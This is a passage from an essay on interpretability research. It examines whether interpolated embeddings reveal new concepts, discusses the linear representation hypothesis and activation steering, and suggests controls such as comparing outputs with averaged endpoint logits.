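If the layers after the mixture are close to linear over this path, each word's logit at the midpoint is about the average of its logits at the two ends. Averaging the logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of each word's two probabilities (the square root of their product) and rescaling the results to add up to one. The endpoint probabilities in this table are invented.

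| Colour | Apples | Bananas | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean | Share of the three colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.353 | 0.06 | 17% |
| Green | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.200 | 0.19 | 57% |
| Yellow | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.405 | 0.09 | 26% |

Green becomes the top answer because it is a reasonable second answer for both fruits, while red and yellow are each very unlikely for one of them. All other words together have a probability of 4% at one endpoint and 4.5% at the other, so they can add at most √(0.04 × 0.045) ≈ 0.04 to the total at the midpoint. Green therefore gets at least 50% there. With these numbers, it is the top answer from t = 0.23 to t = 0.66, although nothing in the calculation represents a green fruit.

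Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, show that this happens exactly when one mixes the vectors from which a model computes its output probabilities. A straight path between two such vectors favours outputs that both endpoints allow (a logical "and"), whereas averaging the probabilities favours outputs that either endpoint allows (an "or"). In CLIP, the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" made a picture of a black-and-white dog much more likely than either endpoint did. In a language model, a path between contexts that suggested "Paris" and "Berlin" raised the probability of words such as "the" and "called".

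Marro and colleagues mixed the vectors before the first layer, so the mixture passed through every layer of the model, and those layers are not generally linear. The invented numbers are not evidence that Llama 3 averaged its logits. But Janiak and colleagues found nearly steady change between some similar words, such as "mist" and "dust", so approximate averaging is plausible for apples and bananas. Researchers should rule out such averaging before they conclude that the model has a new concept.

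A broader test in the same paper doesn't rule it out. Marro and colleagues asked four yes-or-no questions about each of 50 pairs of objects. In 21% of the usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" at some point went at least 0.05 outside the range between its endpoint values. They argue that simple interpolation can't explain this. Averaged probabilities do always stay within the range, but averaged logits can leave it whenever a third answer is possible, as green is in the table, and Marro and colleagues note that the models sometimes gave other answers. The changes were also fairly steep, averaging 6.2 on a measure where a perfectly steady change from t = 0 to t = 1 would score 1.

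Their other main experiment extends interpolation to time. They reduced the "duration" of words by giving them less weight in attention and moving their positions closer together. As they shortened four repetitions of "apple" in a prompt to Llama 3, its count fell from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. Across 200 counting tasks, the models gave on average 74% of the possible counts at some duration, whereas an answer that never changed would have covered 26%. This is decent evidence that the models treat the number of repetitions as a quantity. The models could estimate it from the total attention weight, for example, without representing half a word.

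### Controls for the green fruit

The easiest control is to record the logits at both endpoints, compute their weighted average at each t, and compare these averages with the model's actual outputs. If the averages predict when green appears and how probable it becomes, no new concept is needed to explain the result.

One can also choose pairs for which the explanations predict different answers. Fire engines are typically red and school buses yellow, and neither is often green. If the midpoint still gives "green", that may be the model's default answer for an unclear word. If it gives "orange", the model might be interpolating the colour itself, though one would first need to check that "orange" isn't the second choice for both vehicles. A random vector at the same distance from "apples", or the average embedding of many fruits, would test for a default answer more directly.

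A concept should also have stable properties. If the mixture stands for one particular fruit, its colour, taste, shape and price should fit together, and the answers should stay the same when the questions are reworded. If averaging is responsible, each answer will be whatever apples and bananas share on that question. Asking the model to repeat the word can't distinguish these explanations, because averaging also predicts that no third word will come up unless it is fairly likely at both ends. Comparing the mixture's activation in the middle layers with the activations for pears, limes and other real fruits would be more informative.

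### States between unrelated concepts

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal for research into distinctions that a model uses but that people have no adequate concept for. It suggests that some of these might lie between unrelated ideas, such as love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The paper's examples are hypothetical.

Pierucci and colleagues accept that a midpoint's existence is uninteresting, since any two vectors have one. They say it becomes relevant if it lies in a stable region, takes part in later computation, changes the output systematically or responds consistently to interventions. Almost every midpoint would meet at least one of these conditions, because the later layers compute something from any state they receive, and running the same state again gives the same result. Lying in a stable region isn't enough either,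 because the midpoint might be on the plateau around love, where the network would treat it as love.

In one imagined result, a model describes relationships increasingly in terms of consistency and limitation as its activations move from love towards Gödel. Averaging the logits for the two subjects could produce the same effect, because words like "consistent" and "incomplete" fit both subjects and would become more likely relative to words that fit only one.

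The paper's general criteria are more demanding. A candidate must be identifiable across many contexts, interventions on it must have specific effects, and human descriptions of it must remain weak or unstable while the internal structure stays the same. Pierucci and colleagues also recommend random directions and matched lengths as controls, and confirming each finding on new data with a fixed procedure. Applied to a midpoint, success could mean the following:

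1. The midpoint has an effect that the endpoints' averaged logits don't predict.
2. The effect recurs with new sentences about love and Gödel, but not at the midpoints of other unrelated pairs.
3. Ordinary text sometimes puts the model into this state, and removing the state then changes what the model does.
4. A simple classifier can predict when the state occurs, but people who have studied many examples can't describe it well enough to do so.

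The third condition matters most because Pierucci and colleagues are looking for distinctions that the model itself uses, and a state that only an experimenter can produce isn't one of them. The fourth condition can only be met provisionally, since someone may find a good description later.

They also argue mathematically that there are more possible properties of internal states than finite descriptions. This is correct if the states form an infinite set, but, as they acknowledge, nearly all of those properties are arbitrary collections of states. The argument is therefore little evidence of which properties a trained model uses.

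### The case for directions

If adding a vector to an activation makes a model write in French, this suggests, but does not prove, that the model represents French as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that models represent concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of it. In the first, the difference between the two words in a matched pair, such as "king" and "queen", points the same way for every pair. In the second, a linear classifier can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector changes the concept and leaves others alone.

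They prove that the three are connected at the last layer. There, the logit of a word y is λ·γ(y), where λ is the activation for the context and γ(y) is the word's output vector. The logit of "queen" minus that of "king" is therefore

λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the difference vectors for all pairs that differ only in gender are parallel, a single direction measures gender for every pair. Adding a vector changes only gender if its inner product with this direction is positive and its inner products with the directions for other concepts are zero.

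Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. For 26, matched pairs of words aligned with a common direction much better than random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. After "Long live the", adding the vector for gender made "queen" more likely than "king" without changing the relative probability of "king" and "King". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows theoretically, in a simplified model, that next-token training and gradient descent together favour such directions.

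This is a strong case, but mostly for the last layer. Park, Choe and Veitch leave the intermediate layers, where researchers usually steer, to future work. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, where the proofs don't apply. Nobody has fully explained why the structure is clearest there.

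A result for one concept doesn't necessarily hold for others. Lee and colleagues describe a study that found linear relations in two models for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

Claims about angles need care. Training depends only on the products λ·γ(y), so one could apply any invertible matrix to all the activations and adjust the output vectors to keep those products the same. This preserves straight paths and midpoints but not angles or lengths, so a spherical path would generally become a different path. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore choose a measure of angle under which independent concepts should be perpendicular. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't,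 so a claim based on them needs random concepts as a control. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

### Hewitt's objection

Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the additive structure of a transformer's residual stream guarantees nothing useful for steering. A late activation in the stream is a sum of the layers' contributions, and some researchers justify steering on the grounds that adding one more vector to this sum seems natural. But adding a vector at one layer changes the input to every later layer, and each of those layers then changes its own contribution in a nonlinear way.

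For example, suppose a layer acts on a single number and turns h into h + max(0, h − 1). Raising h from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, but raising h from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 3. The second increase has twice the effect of the first, though both are the same size and the layer only adds to the residual stream.

Hewitt says that the note isn't about the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt accepts that logits are linear in the last activation and that steering often works to some extent, perhaps because residual connections make additive solutions easier to learn. This position is compatible with the evidence from Park, Choe and Veitch that many concepts have directions near the output. Hewitt shows that the architecture doesn't guarantee such directions in earlier layers, so researchers have to establish them there by experiment.

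### What successful steering shows

Getting the expected result once by adding a vector to an activation is weak evidence that a concept is represented as a direction, because small steps also work on a curve. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle. Adding the difference between Tuesday and Monday to Monday's state gives exactly Tuesday. If "one day later" is a direction, adding the same vector to Thursday's state should give Friday, but the result lies outside the circle and 18° back from Thursday towards Wednesday. To support the claim that the concept is a direction, the same vector has to work from many starting points.

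Steering should also leave other properties alone, and this can fail even at the last layer. In Gemma 3 4B, Park, Nief and colleagues added the vector of a linear classifier that detects third-person verbs. This turned "maintain" into "maintains", but on the way it gave a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to". They then took small steps Δλ that solve

Cov(γ)·Δλ = ε·β,

where β is the classifier's vector, ε is small, and Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The covariance changes as the probabilities change, so the path bends. They prove that an ideal version of this path reaches a given classifier score with the least possible change to the original distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In their experiments, it also disturbed other words less.

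Sarfati and colleagues saw a similar problem with the lists of numbers described earlier. Steering along a linear classifier for the mean pushed the model's predictions away from the shape of a normal distribution. A linear classifier may therefore detect a concept accurately even if the best way to change it is to follow a curved path.

### What a failed straight path shows

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. A single good counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis, but nothing refutes the weak one, because its defenders can always say that the failed feature wasn't one of the "some". They therefore want researchers to specify one model, layer, feature and set of inputs for each claim, and whether it concerns the information in an activation or the model's use of that information. For claims about information,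 they propose that a feature is linearly represented if a linear function of the activation predicts it with a small enough error.

By this definition, a straight path can fail even for a linearly represented feature. Suppose the weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a state's score for each day is its distance from the centre in that day's direction. Monday's state then scores 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days. The correct day always scores highest, so a linear classifier is perfectly accurate. But the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes near the centre, far from the circle. Lee and colleagues list weekdays among the counterexamples to the hypothesis, but weekdays on a circle would meet their definition if we judge it by classifier accuracy.

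The failure may also come from how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the researchers instead labeled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

Researchers who argue that a feature is not a direction should first rule out unnatural activation lengths and badly chosen endpoints as explanations for a failed interpolation. They should then show that the best linear method does poorly on new inputs and that a curved alternative of similar complexity does better.

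### A checklist for readers

- Which model, layer, token position, feature and set of inputs does the claim cover?
- Is the claim about what an activation contains, or about what the model does with it?
- Would averaging the endpoints' logits give the same outputs?
- Are the states in between realistic, and does ordinary input ever produce them?
- Do paths between random or unrelated endpoints do just as well?
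- If the claim is about parts, did the researchers also record the states for the other combinations?
- If the claim is about steering, does the same vector work from many starting points and leave other properties alone?
- Did the researchers choose their examples before seeing the results, and do they report the failures?
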